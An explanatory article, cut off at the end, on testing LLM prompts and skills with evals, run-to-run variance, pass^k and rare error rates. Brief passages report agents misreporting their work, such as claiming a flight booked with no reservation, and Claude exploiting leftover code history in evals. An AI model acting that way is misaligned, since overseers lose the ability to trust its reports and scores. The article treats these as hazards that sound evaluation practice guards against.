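# Evaluation-driven development of LLM prompts and skills, and the evidence for error rates below one in 100,000

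## Prompts, skills, evals and what one error in 100,000 means

A large language model can do many jobs without retraining because the people who deploy it can give it instructions in ordinary language. Evaluation-driven development means improving those instructions by testing them. A team runs the model on a set of example requests, grades the results, changes the wording and runs the set again. Practitioners call such a test an "eval". The process resembles ordinary software testing, except that a language model may answer the same request differently each time, and nobody can list in advance everything users will ask.

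The instructions are either prompts or skills. A prompt is the fixed text that a team gives a model for a job, separate from what the user then types. A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that a model loads when a request calls for it. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the model receives only the name and description of each installed skill at startup. If a description seems to fit the job, the model reads the folder's main file, SKILL.md, and then opens any other files it needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned the format into an open standard in December 2025.

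This arrangement gives a skill an extra way to fail. The model may never open excellent instructions because the skill's description is too narrow, or may open them for the wrong job because it is too broad. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* therefore treats triggering as something to test separately from output quality. Skills can help a good deal when the model uses them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 87 tasks with and without human-written skills, on 18 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to tools and files. With skills, the average share of successful runs rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points across combinations, so a team cannot assume that a skill that helped elsewhere will help on its own system.

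A hypothetical online retailer's refund policy lets customers return goods within 30 days of delivery and faulty goods within a year, but final-sale goods only if they arrived damaged. A prompt contains this policy and tells the model to approve or refuse each refund request. The retailer receives one million requests a month.

### Cases, trials and graders

A case is one test input with the criteria for passing. For the retailer, a case might be a request to return an unopened kettle 31 days after delivery, with "refuse" as the correct decision. A trial is one run of the system on one case. The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial passed, and the pass rate is the share of trials that the grader passes. Code can grade the kettle decision if the model writes it in a fixed field, but a person or a second model has to judge whether the explanation was clear. Graders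 also make mistakes, which matter more as the errors they look for become rarer.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same scheme, but calls a case a "task". It also distinguishes between what a model reports and what it has done. A flight-booking agent's last message may state that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only that message will pass the trial. To see what happened, someone has to check the database or read the trace, the full record of the run with its tool calls and intermediate steps.

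The cases that a team runs repeatedly during development form its eval set. Each round of use makes the set a slightly worse measure. Someone sees the kettle case fail, adds a sentence about counting days and sees it pass. After forty such edits, the prompt may work considerably better on the eval set than for next month's customers. Teams therefore also keep a held-out set of cases that they never use to choose or edit a prompt. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, makes this point about the prompts of model graders, but it holds for any prompt. Overfitting can occur even if no test case appears in the prompt's text, because every decision based on the results carries some information from the cases into the wording.

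### Why the same case can pass and then fail

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two trials of the same case can therefore diverge as soon as several tokens have similar probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the system always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt and the same request should produce the same text every time.

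In practice, the same prompt often produces different outputs, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the hardware adds the numbers for each request. Other users' traffic can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the output.

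Pass rates can differ by several percentage points between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the same 500 software problems ten times in each of twelve configurations, for 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Pass rates still varied at temperature zero, where one agent scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, also allows a comparison of individual tasks. Two of its experimental conditions differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. At temperature zero, the first attempts at 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one condition and failed in the other.

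These are long jobs, so an early difference can grow. A refund decision is one short answer and is probably more consistent, but the model may still approve a borderline request on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday with the same prompt. It is better to think of each case as having a probability of passing than as one the prompt "gets right" or "gets wrong".

### pass@k and pass^k

When results vary from trial to trial, a team has to decide which kind of success matters. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials passes, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k pass. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials. Over three trials, its probability of passing at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98, and its probability of passing every time is 0.75³, or about 0.42.

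pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can run the unit tests on five attempts and keep the one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where nobody sorts the good attempts from the bad before they reach the customer. The refund prompt is a job of this second kind.

To estimate pass^k or pass@k for a case, a team runs more than k trials and counts the passes. Suppose 8 of 10 trials pass and k is 3. The ten trials contain 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of those groups contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Only two trials failed, so every group of three contains at least one pass, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. In general, with c passes in n trials, the estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k) and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of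 ways to choose b things from a. The team then averages each estimate over the cases.

Two prompts with the same average pass rate can differ in how consistently they handle each case. Suppose two refund prompts each pass 75% of the time. With the first, every case has a 75% chance of passing on each run, so pass^3 is 42%. With the second, three-quarters of the cases always pass and the rest always fail, so pass^3 is 75%. Because the second prompt always fails on the same cases, someone can find the defect and perhaps fix it, whereas the first can fail on any case. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to average success rates partly because such rates cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often.

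Real systems fall in between. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every problem had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. So the agent solved some problems nearly every time, others almost never, and a middle group on some runs but not others.

### One error in 100,000

The retailer ultimately cares about how many wrong decisions reach customers. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the requests that a system meets in use, such as how many arrive within 30 days, concern faulty goods or leave out the order number. The residual error rate is the probability that the released system fails on a request drawn from that profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the simplest form of the calculation,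 a sum over all requests. For a system that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same input, the calculation can be adapted by multiplying each kind of request's share of the traffic by the probability of failure on that kind, then adding up the products.

With one million requests a month, and assuming a 30-day month and even traffic, the rates work out as follows.

| Residual error rate | One error in | Errors a month | On average, one every |
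|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 requests | 10,000 | 4 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 requests | 1,000 | 43 minutes |
| 0.001% | 100,000 requests | 10 | 3 days |

A 99% pass rate on an eval set would please most teams, but in a system that handles a million refund requests a month, it could mean that ten thousand people a month get a refund they weren't owed or don't get one they were owed.

The bottom row gives an average, so it does not guarantee 100,000 correct decisions between errors. If failures are independent, the probability of no error in 100,000 requests is 0.99999 raised to the power 100,000, or about 37%, and the retailer would see an error-free month about once in 22,000 months. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats reliability both as a failure probability and as the probability of a failure-free run of future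 operation. It should be clear which of the two a reliability claim refers to.

Rare kinds of request can account for most of the total error rate. Suppose 0.1% of the retailer's customers pay partly with a gift card, and the model decides 1% of their requests wrongly. Those 1,000 requests produce 10 errors a month, which uses up the whole allowance at one in 100,000 even if the model decides every other request correctly. Yet a random sample of 200 requests has less than a one-in-five chance of including even one gift-card case. If a second retailer of the same size used the same prompt and 5% of its customers paid this way, its gift-card errors alone would come to 500 a month. This difference between users of the same prompt is why Zhao calls reliability a property of the user as much as of the model.

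An error rate of one in 100,000 is similar to the figure Rabanser and colleagues cite for SIL 4, the strictest level in the international standard for electronic safety systems, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the safety figure covers just the dangerous failures of a protective function, while the refund figure covers every wrong decision, most of which a phone call can put right. A business with enough customers may still want an error rate that low. Whether test results can support it depends on the upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with those results.

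### Three questions for an eval

People run evals for different reasons. A team that has just edited its prompt wants to know whether the new version is better, and it can test this with any cases on which the two versions might differ. Hard cases work best, because if both prompts pass every case, the results can't show which is better. If the old refund prompt passes 176 of 200 difficult cases and the new one passes 184, the team has some evidence of improvement, though how much depends on the run-to-run noise. But it has learned almost nothing about how many errors to expect next month, because difficult cases make up a far larger share of the eval set than of the traffic.

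A team may instead want to know what goes wrong. The traces then matter more than the pass rate, and the team may learn more from one unforeseen failure than from a hundred passes. Or the team may want to know how often the system will fail in use. Only this last question requires cases that represent the operational profile, and it requires a great many of them if the failure rate is low.

Much of the argument about evals is between people who start with different questions. Anthropic recommends writing evals before the system can pass them, so that they define what a planned feature has to do. hamel.dev says "Generally no" to this approach and recommends reading real traces first, then writing tests for the failures found there. Zhao separates tests that look for faults from tests that support a claim about reliability, because a suite built to provoke failures does not by itself show how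 often customers will encounter them.

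## The case for writing evals before prompts

In December 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, on his weblog. She called the secret of a good system prompt (another name for a team's fixed prompt) boring but crucial: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them." In her method, the developer first collects messages that the model handles badly by default, then finds a prompt that makes those tests pass. The developer next looks for messages where the model applies the new prompt wrongly, fixes the prompt, adds more tests and starts again.

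Askell called this test-driven development, after the older programming practice of writing a test, watching it fail, and then writing the code that makes it pass. Her version starts from the model's actual failures, so somebody has to run the model and look at its answers first, then write the tests, and then write the prompt.

A month earlier, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed a longer process for agents, systems in which a model uses tools over many steps, in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*. They reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 tools and arrived at four stages: plan the evaluation, develop the test cases, evaluate before and after release, and use the results to improve the system. For a tax assistant, tax professionals would supply awkward cases, such as disputed home-office deductions, and a language model would generate rare ones, such as a business going through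 a merger.

Xia and colleagues also explained why test-driven development doesn't carry over unchanged. It assumes that requirements stay fixed and that an answer is simply right or wrong. A fixed set of test cases also can't anticipate behaviour that appears only when the agent receives new kinds of input. Their remedy was to keep evaluating after release and revise the cases as problems appeared.

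### Why write the evals first

The best argument for writing evals first is that each test case forces someone to decide what the correct answer is. Anthropic's 2026 guide to evals points out that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about unusual requests. Suppose a customer of the refund retailer buys a final-sale kettle that looks perfect on arrival but stops heating two months later because of a manufacturing defect. It is unclear whether the kettle "arrived damaged". A prompt can repeat the policy without resolving this, but a test case must give "approve" or "refuse" as the correct answer, so somebody has to ask whoever owns the policy, preferably before a customer raises the question. According to Anthropic, teams that wait end up inferring their success criteria from a live system.

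Writing evals first also helps keep instructions short, because it discourages advice about problems the model doesn't have. Anthropic's documentation for skill authors recommends running Claude on representative tasks without a skill, noting where it fails, and building three test scenarios around those failures. The author then measures Claude's performance on these scenarios without the skill and writes just enough instruction to pass them.

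A third argument is that evals help a team assess new models quickly. Anthropic often builds features that work only passably today, betting that models will improve within a few months. If the evals include cases that the current model mostly fails, the team can see on the day a new model arrives which of those features now work well.

Anthropic does not always write evals first. Its coding agent, Claude Code, began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and users, and evals came later. According to the copy of its instructions in Public Agent Wiki's *skill-creator skill (anthropics/skills)*, Anthropic's skill-creator, a tool that helps people write and test skills, drafts the skill before it writes two or three test requests. The case for writing evals first rests on practitioners' experience rather than on a comparison between teams that wrote evals first and teams that wrote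 them later. That experience better supports the more modest rule of deciding what counts as success before spending weeks on edits.

### The loop, step by step

A team starts by defining success. Schmid (2026), in *Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills*, suggests asking whether the result is usable, whether it follows the instructions, and how much time and text the model used. For the refund prompt, success might mean the right decision in a fixed field and an explanation that names the rule applied. Both Schmid and Anthropic advise grading the result rather than the steps the agent took, because agents often find valid methods that the test's designer didn't think of.

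The next step is to collect test cases. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple cases taken from real failures a great start. Before launch, they can come from the checks developers already make by hand, and after launch, from bug reports and support requests. A set this small is enough at first because early edits tend to have large effects. An edit that raises the true pass rate from 50% to 80% will move a 40-case set from about 20 passes to about 32, which is hard to mistake for noise. A later edit that raises the rate by two percentage points would add less than one pass on average, so a mature system needs a larger or harder set.

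A team can't collect failures from a product that has no users yet. O'Reilly describes an education start-up, a composite of several consulting projects, that generated about 50 student questions instead. Subject experts marked each of the system's answers as helpful or not and gave reasons. The system handled questions about course content well and questions about timelines less well, so the team knew what to work on next.

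Each case needs a reference solution, a known output that passes all its graders. Writing one shows that the case is solvable and that the graders work. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests required a particular location. An agent could therefore write a correct script and still fail. If a strong model fails all 100 trials of a case, Anthropic first suspects that the case is faulty.

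The set also has to include cases where a behaviour should not occur. When Anthropic built web search for its Claude.ai chat product, the model had to look up the weather but answer "who founded Apple?" from memory. If the set had contained only questions that need a search, a model that searched for nearly everything would have scored well. The team therefore tested both kinds of question, and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the eval to find a good balance. The retailer could make the same mistake by collecting only complaints from customers whom the model wrongly refused, because a prompt that approved every request would then score 100%.

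Each trial should start from a clean environment. In some internal evals, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left over from earlier trials. Sharing a machine can also lower scores, because several trials may run out of memory and fail together for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

Then someone reads the traces, because a failed trial may come from a real mistake or from a grader that rejected a good answer. On one flight-booking problem, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned, so the grader failed it. The team edits the prompt only after reading the traces, then reruns the whole set, because a change that fixes one case can break another.

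### Capability evals and regression evals

Anthropic distinguishes capability evals from regression evals. A capability eval measures what the system can't yet do reliably, so its pass rate should start low. A regression eval checks that the system still does what it used to do, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop means something has probably broken.

The retailer's capability set might contain refunds split between a gift card and a bank card, where the prompt passes 40% of trials, and its regression set might contain ordinary returns within 30 days. As the prompt improves, the split refunds start to pass almost every time. They no longer help the team choose between prompts, but the team can move them to the regression set to catch later damage. The capability set then needs harder cases. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its evals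 tested coding in a single attempt, while the model had improved on longer and more complex jobs.

### Testing a skill

A skill's author needs to know whether the skill improves the work at all. The direct test is to run the same cases with and without it, as Li and colleagues did across their benchmark. For each case, skill-creator starts two agents at the same time, one with the skill and one without. If the author is revising an existing skill, the second agent gets the old version. Each agent works in a clean context, so nothing from one run can leak into another. The tool records the pass rate, time taken and number of tokens.

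A skill can make a large difference. In *Evaluating Skills*, Xu (2026) tested skills that LangChain, which makes software for building agents, had written for its own products. Claude Code completed 82% of the tasks with the skills and 9% without them. Those tasks depended on LangChain's own tools, where a general model has the most to gain from instructions. NVIDIA makes the same comparison before it publishes a skill, and has released results for more than 300 skills.

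The usefulness of such a comparison depends on its checks. The documentation for the open skill standard, Agent Skills, recommends specific, observable checks, such as whether a bar chart has labelled axes. "The output is good" is too vague to grade, and a check for one exact phrase fails correct answers that use other words. Skill-creator's instructions also warn about checks that pass both with and without the skill. If every run produces a PDF, checking for a PDF doesn't measure the skill's effect.

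For qualities that are hard to reduce to such checks, skill-creator offers a blind comparison. A separate model picks the better of two outputs without being told which version of the skill produced each. Another model then reads both skills and both traces to explain why the chosen output was better. Blinding prevents the judge from favouring a version because it is new, though the judge may still assess quality poorly.

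Anthropic's main example of a repair is its own PDF skill, which struggled with forms that had no fillable fields because Claude had to place text at exact coordinates with nothing to guide it. Evals isolated this failure, and Anthropic changed the skill to work out positions from the coordinates of text already on the page. Anthropic gives no pass rates from before and after the change, so the example shows how evals can locate a defect but not how much the fix helped.

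### Testing whether a skill loads

On one of Xu's tasks, Claude Code never opened the relevant skill until it was told to use skills, and even then it did so only 70% of the time. It loaded skills consistently once Xu's team put the guidance in a file that it always reads. Claude Code also sometimes chose the wrong skill when about 20 similar ones were installed, but it chose correctly every time with 12.

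Skill loading therefore needs its own test cases. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* recommends about 20 realistic requests, half of which should trigger the skill. The most useful requests in the other half are near misses, which share vocabulary with the skill's task but need a different procedure. For a skill that decides refunds, "you approved my refund last week, where is the money?" is a near miss, while "write me a poem" tests almost nothing.

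The skill's author runs each request three times and counts how often the skill loads. A request that should trigger the skill passes if the skill loads in at least two of the runs, and a request that should not trigger it passes if the skill loads in at most one. The author revises the skill's description using failures from about 60% of the requests and chooses the version that does best on the other 40%. The author then tests that version on five to ten new requests.

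This procedure is good for comparing descriptions, but it is a coarse measure of reliability. If a skill loads on 70% of runs for some request, it has a 78% chance of loading on at least two runs out of three, so the request will usually pass even though the skill fails to load on 30% of runs.

When Anthropic tried skill-creator's description tuning on six of its public document skills, triggering improved on five. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the new descriptions were no better and each comparison were a coin toss, at least five of the six would look better about 11% of the time. Schmid's example better shows how much a description can matter. His skill for writing code with Google's Gemini models rose from a 66.7% pass rate to 100% on about 20 cases, and rewriting the description alone fixed five of the seven failures. The 100% probably overstates the skill's performance,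 since he improved it using the same cases that produced the score.

### When a skill is no longer needed

Running the evals without the skill can also show when the skill may no longer be needed. Anthropic distinguishes skills that help a model do something it can't do consistently from skills that record how a particular team wants a job done. A better model may not need the first kind. If it passes the evals without the skill, the skill's author can consider removing it, along with the text it adds to the model's context.

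The second kind lasts longer. A stronger model may apply the retailer's 30-day rule better, but it can't work out by reasoning alone that the retailer chose 30 days instead of 45. Evals for this kind have to check that the skill matches the policy, including after the policy changes.

### Evals in continuous integration

Software teams commonly use continuous integration, which automatically tests each proposed change and can block it if a test fails. Evals can check changes to prompts and skills in the same way. Apache Magpie's *Eval-driven development* treats a skill as unfinished until it has an eval suite, and the project requires evals for a release.

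Anthropic's course material includes an example set at an insurer. The team keeps 20 to 50 real tasks and runs them every night and whenever someone edits the agent's skills or CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. For each task, the system restores the code as it was before the original work, removes the eval files so the agent can't find its own checks, and adds the instructions being tested.

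Suppose an employee shortening CLAUDE.md deletes a line that forbids logging full responses from the claims service. The line looks redundant because another safeguard already keeps fields marked as personal data out of the logs. But in the test claim, an unmarked free-text field holds a customer's name and phone number. Claude now logs the whole response, and the older safeguard doesn't catch it. A separate check for logged responses fails, so the employee restores the line. Without that test case, a later editor would have no easy way to learn why the line was there. Anthropic also recommends turning every production incident into a permanent eval, so that the suite gradually becomes a record of what has gone wrong.

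The insurer's gate requires every eval to pass, so it can block harmless changes when results vary between runs. If each of 50 evals has a 99% chance of passing, all 50 pass only about 61% of the time, and the gate would block roughly two in five harmless changes. Anthropic allows for a lower threshold, and a team could also repeat the failed evals before rejecting a change.

### What the view claims about reliability

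Advocates of this approach claim that evals reveal changes before they reach users and stop old failures from returning unnoticed. They don't claim that passing the evals establishes a failure rate. Anthropic warns that automated evals can create "false confidence" when they don't match real use, and compares testing methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another may cover. The company relies on production monitoring, user feedback and human review to catch what the evals miss.

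Even if the retailer drew 50 cases at random from its traffic, a prompt that failed on 2% of requests would pass all 50 about 36% of the time, and would then make 20,000 wrong decisions a month. Cases chosen because they once failed are even weaker evidence of the overall failure rate. They can show that the model now gets the final-sale kettle right, but they can't reveal a kind of request that nobody thought to include, which is why hamel.dev recommends starting with the traces.

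## The case for studying real failures first

In *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (2025), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar define the practice as writing evaluators before building features, and answer "Generally no". Husain and Shankar, who have taught evals to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, argue that ordinary software fails in fairly predictable ways, while a language model can fail in more ways than anyone can list. A team that writes its tests in advance therefore tests for the errors it has imagined, which may not be the errors the model makes.

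A wrong guess can waste a lot of work. A check written in code takes little effort, but hamel.dev estimates that a model grader for one type of failure needs at least 100 examples labelled by people, plus weekly maintenance. The refund retailer might spend two weeks on a grader for forged receipts while mistakes in counting the 30 days go unfixed in ordinary requests. Some failures happen because the team never told the model what it wanted, so hamel.dev recommends adding the missing instruction first and automating a check only if the failure persists.

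Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints that a team can state exactly in advance, such as "never mention competitors". Before writing the prompt, the retailer could write a check that no reply contains a full card number, because nothing in the traces would change what counts as passing.

In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), Husain and Shankar complain that commercial eval tools steer teams towards ready-made metrics before the teams have looked at their data. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, on Husain's site, describes teams that celebrated a 10% rise in a "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks.

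### How error analysis works

Husain and Shankar's alternative is error analysis, which they adapted from qualitative research. A team reads traces to learn which failures occur before deciding what to test. It first gathers about 100 traces that cover different users and kinds of request. Before launch, it can generate traces from synthetic requests.

One person who knows the customers and the policy then reads at least 30 traces and writes a free-form note on each one where something went wrong. For the retailer, this might be the head of customer service. The note describes the first failure in the trace, because early mistakes cause later ones. If the model misreads a delivery date, it will probably go on to make a wrong decision and give a wrong explanation. The person doesn't try to diagnose causes yet, and also notes problems that aren't the model's fault. For example, a reply might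 say that a parcel has shipped but leave out the tracking link because the system can't fetch one.

hamel.dev wants a person to read those 30 traces without help because a model's suggestions could bias the reader's judgement. After that, an AI agent can search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool that also checks earlier traces for each new pattern and picks the next ones to read.

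The reader next groups the notes into error classes and counts the traces in each. A model can propose the groups, but a person has to check them, because the model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues, although they need different fixes.

Suppose the retailer's head of customer service reviews 100 traces and finds failures in 26. One note reads: "Ordered 1 March, delivered 9 March, asked on 5 April. Refused as too late, but it's only day 27." The final count of failures might look like this.

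| Error class | Traces | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the 30 days from the order date | 9 | Correct the prompt and add cases that contain both dates |
| Decides on one item when the customer asks about several | 6 | Change the output format, which has room for only one decision |
| Approves a return but supplies no returns label | 5 | Connect the label system |
| Refuses without naming the rule | 4 | Add an instruction, and build a grader only if the failure persists |
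| Treats wear and tear as "arrived damaged" | 2 | Ask the policy's owner for a definition, then add cases |

The retailer's existing test case about the 31-day kettle return wouldn't have caught the most common error. It gives the number of days since delivery, so the model never has to choose between two dates. Whoever wrote it had thought of the deadline but not of how dates appear in real requests.

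The team can use these counts to set priorities but not to estimate error rates, because it chose the traces for variety. The counts also leave out later failures in each trace, because the team noted only the first. Once the team fixes the date error, some of those nine requests may turn out to have a second fault.

### When to stop reading

The reader stops when new traces neither reveal a new error class nor change an existing one. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. hamel.dev recommends reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing for as long as the reader learns something new, but doesn't specify how many traces in a row without a discovery are enough to stop. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security failures in code repairs by AI agents, stopped when two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new class.

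Saturation is decent evidence that the reader has found the common error classes, but very little evidence that they have found the rare ones. In random traces, a class that affects 3% of requests has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 traces in a row. That chance rises to 37% for a class that affects 1% of requests and 90% for one that affects 0.1%.

Error analysis also has to continue after the first round. hamel.dev recommends reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones each week in between. A new model, a major prompt change or a rise in complaints calls for another round immediately. On their own projects, Husain and Shankar spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation.

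### Criteria drift

People often don't know exactly what they want from a model until they see its output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners who were building checks for a small task. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The participants, who each had up to 40 minutes, marked outputs good or bad while GPT-4 suggested criteria and wrote possible checks for each criterion. The software then kept the checks that best matched the participants' marks.

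Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called these changes criteria drift. They suspected that more time wouldn't have settled the criteria, because new outputs can always raise new questions, as new cases do in court.

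A study of nine people in one short session can show that drift happens, but not how much to expect over months of work. Adding a criterion makes an eval more complete, but relaxing one may only lower the standard to what the model already does. For example, a reader shouldn't start to accept miscounted dates because they have seen the retailer's prompt make that mistake nine times.

Later research also found criteria drift, but showed that experts can specify a good deal in advance. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for AI answers, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three answers. From the prompt alone, one dietitian already required that any recommended cereal contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Much of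 what the dietitians added later concerned presentation. Before seeing the answers, they wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, and afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Experts, lay people and language models also began to write more similar criteria, often about features of the answers they had seen. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether some criteria drift is overfitting to those answers.

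Some apparent drift may also be noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each person's two ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale, which was not statistically significant, and the weight people gave to qualities such as originality stayed stable. Zhang, Wang and Chen also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings. Its ideas seemed to improve in the second round, but the gain disappeared when they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea.

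Refund decisions are less subjective than research ideas, but the retailer could use the same method by mixing a few traces it has already graded into each review. If the head of customer service now fails replies that passed last month, a fall in the pass rate may be due to stricter grading rather than the prompt.

### Pass or fail instead of a score

hamel.dev recommends grading each output as pass or fail instead of scoring it from 1 to 5. Raters disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and unsure raters tend to choose the middle. A pass/fail grade is quicker and makes them decide whether the output was acceptable. To track gradual progress, a team can use several separate checks, so that a reply with four of five required facts passes four of them.

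hamel.dev also argues that scores need larger samples to reveal a difference. This is true only if raters use the scale inconsistently. Consistent scores carry more information than pass/fail grades and would need fewer cases. Zhang and colleagues did find inconsistent scoring, but using fewer points didn't cure it. Ratings of individual qualities, on scales of three or four points, were about as unstable as the overall rating or worse, with agreement between 0.28 and 0.63. A vague criterion will probably stay vague with two options, so the team also has to say precisely what a failure is.

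Anthropic recommends partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Separate pass/fail checks can also record that difference, and they show which failure occurred. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports a complaint from interviews with 19 practitioners that a user's thumbs-down doesn't show this. With either partial credit or separate checks, the retailer has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure a residual error rate.

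hamel.dev is also suspicious of a 100% pass rate, which probably means that the cases are too easy, and suggests that 70% may indicate a more useful test. This is advice about choosing cases, not a target for the product. A team can lower any pass rate by adding harder cases. Anthropic would keep such cases as regression evals. hamel.dev would keep them when a check is very cheap or guards against a serious failure, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information. It would retire an expensive grader that always passes and protects against something minor.

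### Where the two views differ

Part of the dispute is about the name. Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", but its first test cases also come from real failures. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses "evaluation-driven iteration" for a loop of defining requirements, testing, diagnosing failures and fixing them. It ranks understanding a failure above computing an overall score. Husain and Shankar object more narrowly to building graders for failures nobody has observed yet.

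The real disagreement is over how much a team should write down before it sees any outputs. Anthropic would write evals for a planned feature before any traces exist. Husain calls writing a rubric before looking at data a common mistake, and according to hamel.dev, reviewers with a checklist may overlook problems that aren't on it.

Each side has a good case for a different part of the refund job. The policy determines whether a refund is due, whatever the model writes, so the retailer can define those cases before reading any outputs and shouldn't relax them later. It is much harder to predict what will make an explanation confusing or a conversation frustrating, so there the retailer should read outputs first. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring text with language models, also supports combining the two approaches. It accepts that people discover criteria by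 reading outputs, but argues that scoring also needs rules that cover every input, not just the groups somebody has examined.

Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 12 began with informal checks of outputs, while one insisted on having evaluation tools in place before building any functionality. This suggests that checking outputs first is common, but it doesn't show that it works better. Many struggled to turn their results into improvements because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval of documents or the model.

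In a direct test, comparable teams would work on the same product for the same number of hours. Half the teams would write evals first, and half would read traces first. Independent graders would then compare the teams' prompts on new requests from real customers. Neither Anthropic nor Husain and Shankar report such an experiment.

A single team can run a simpler test by listing the error classes it expects before opening any traces, then reading 100 random traces and checking how many of the failures fit the list. If the retailer had predicted 24 of its 26 failures, writing evals first would have done little harm, but if it had predicted only 10, those evals would have missed most of the failures. The number of predicted classes that never appeared would give a rough estimate of the wasted work.

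The case for studying real failures first probably weakens as the prompt improves. When a quarter of the traces contain a failure, a team can learn a great deal from an afternoon of reading them. At an error rate of one in 100,000, a random sample of 100 traces has only a 0.1% chance of containing at least one failure, so the team would have to imagine rare failures or search for them deliberately.

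## The case for separate tests of reliability

Writing evals first and starting with traces are both ways to find faults to fix. Neither measures how often the finished prompt will fail. Software reliability engineers have worked on measuring failure rates since the early 1970s, and they argue that doing so requires separate tests.

Zhao makes this argument for language models. Debug testing is meant to find failures so that their causes can be diagnosed and removed, so it favours hard, varied or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing is meant to establish whether the evidence supports a stated limit on the system's failure rate in use. Zhao compares the two to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner wants to see something closer to ordinary driving. How often a learner stalls in a lesson spent on hill starts is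 therefore a poor estimate of how often they will stall in everyday driving.

By this definition, Anthropic's capability evals and Husain and Shankar's error analysis are both debug testing. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) drew the same distinction for ordinary software and called the second kind operational testing. At the time, only a small minority of industrial organisations used operational testing. Most testers believed that hunting for bugs was a cost-effective way to make software reliable enough.

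### Failure probability as a sum

Written out, Zhao's sum over all possible requests is:

failure probability = Σ P(x) × F(x)

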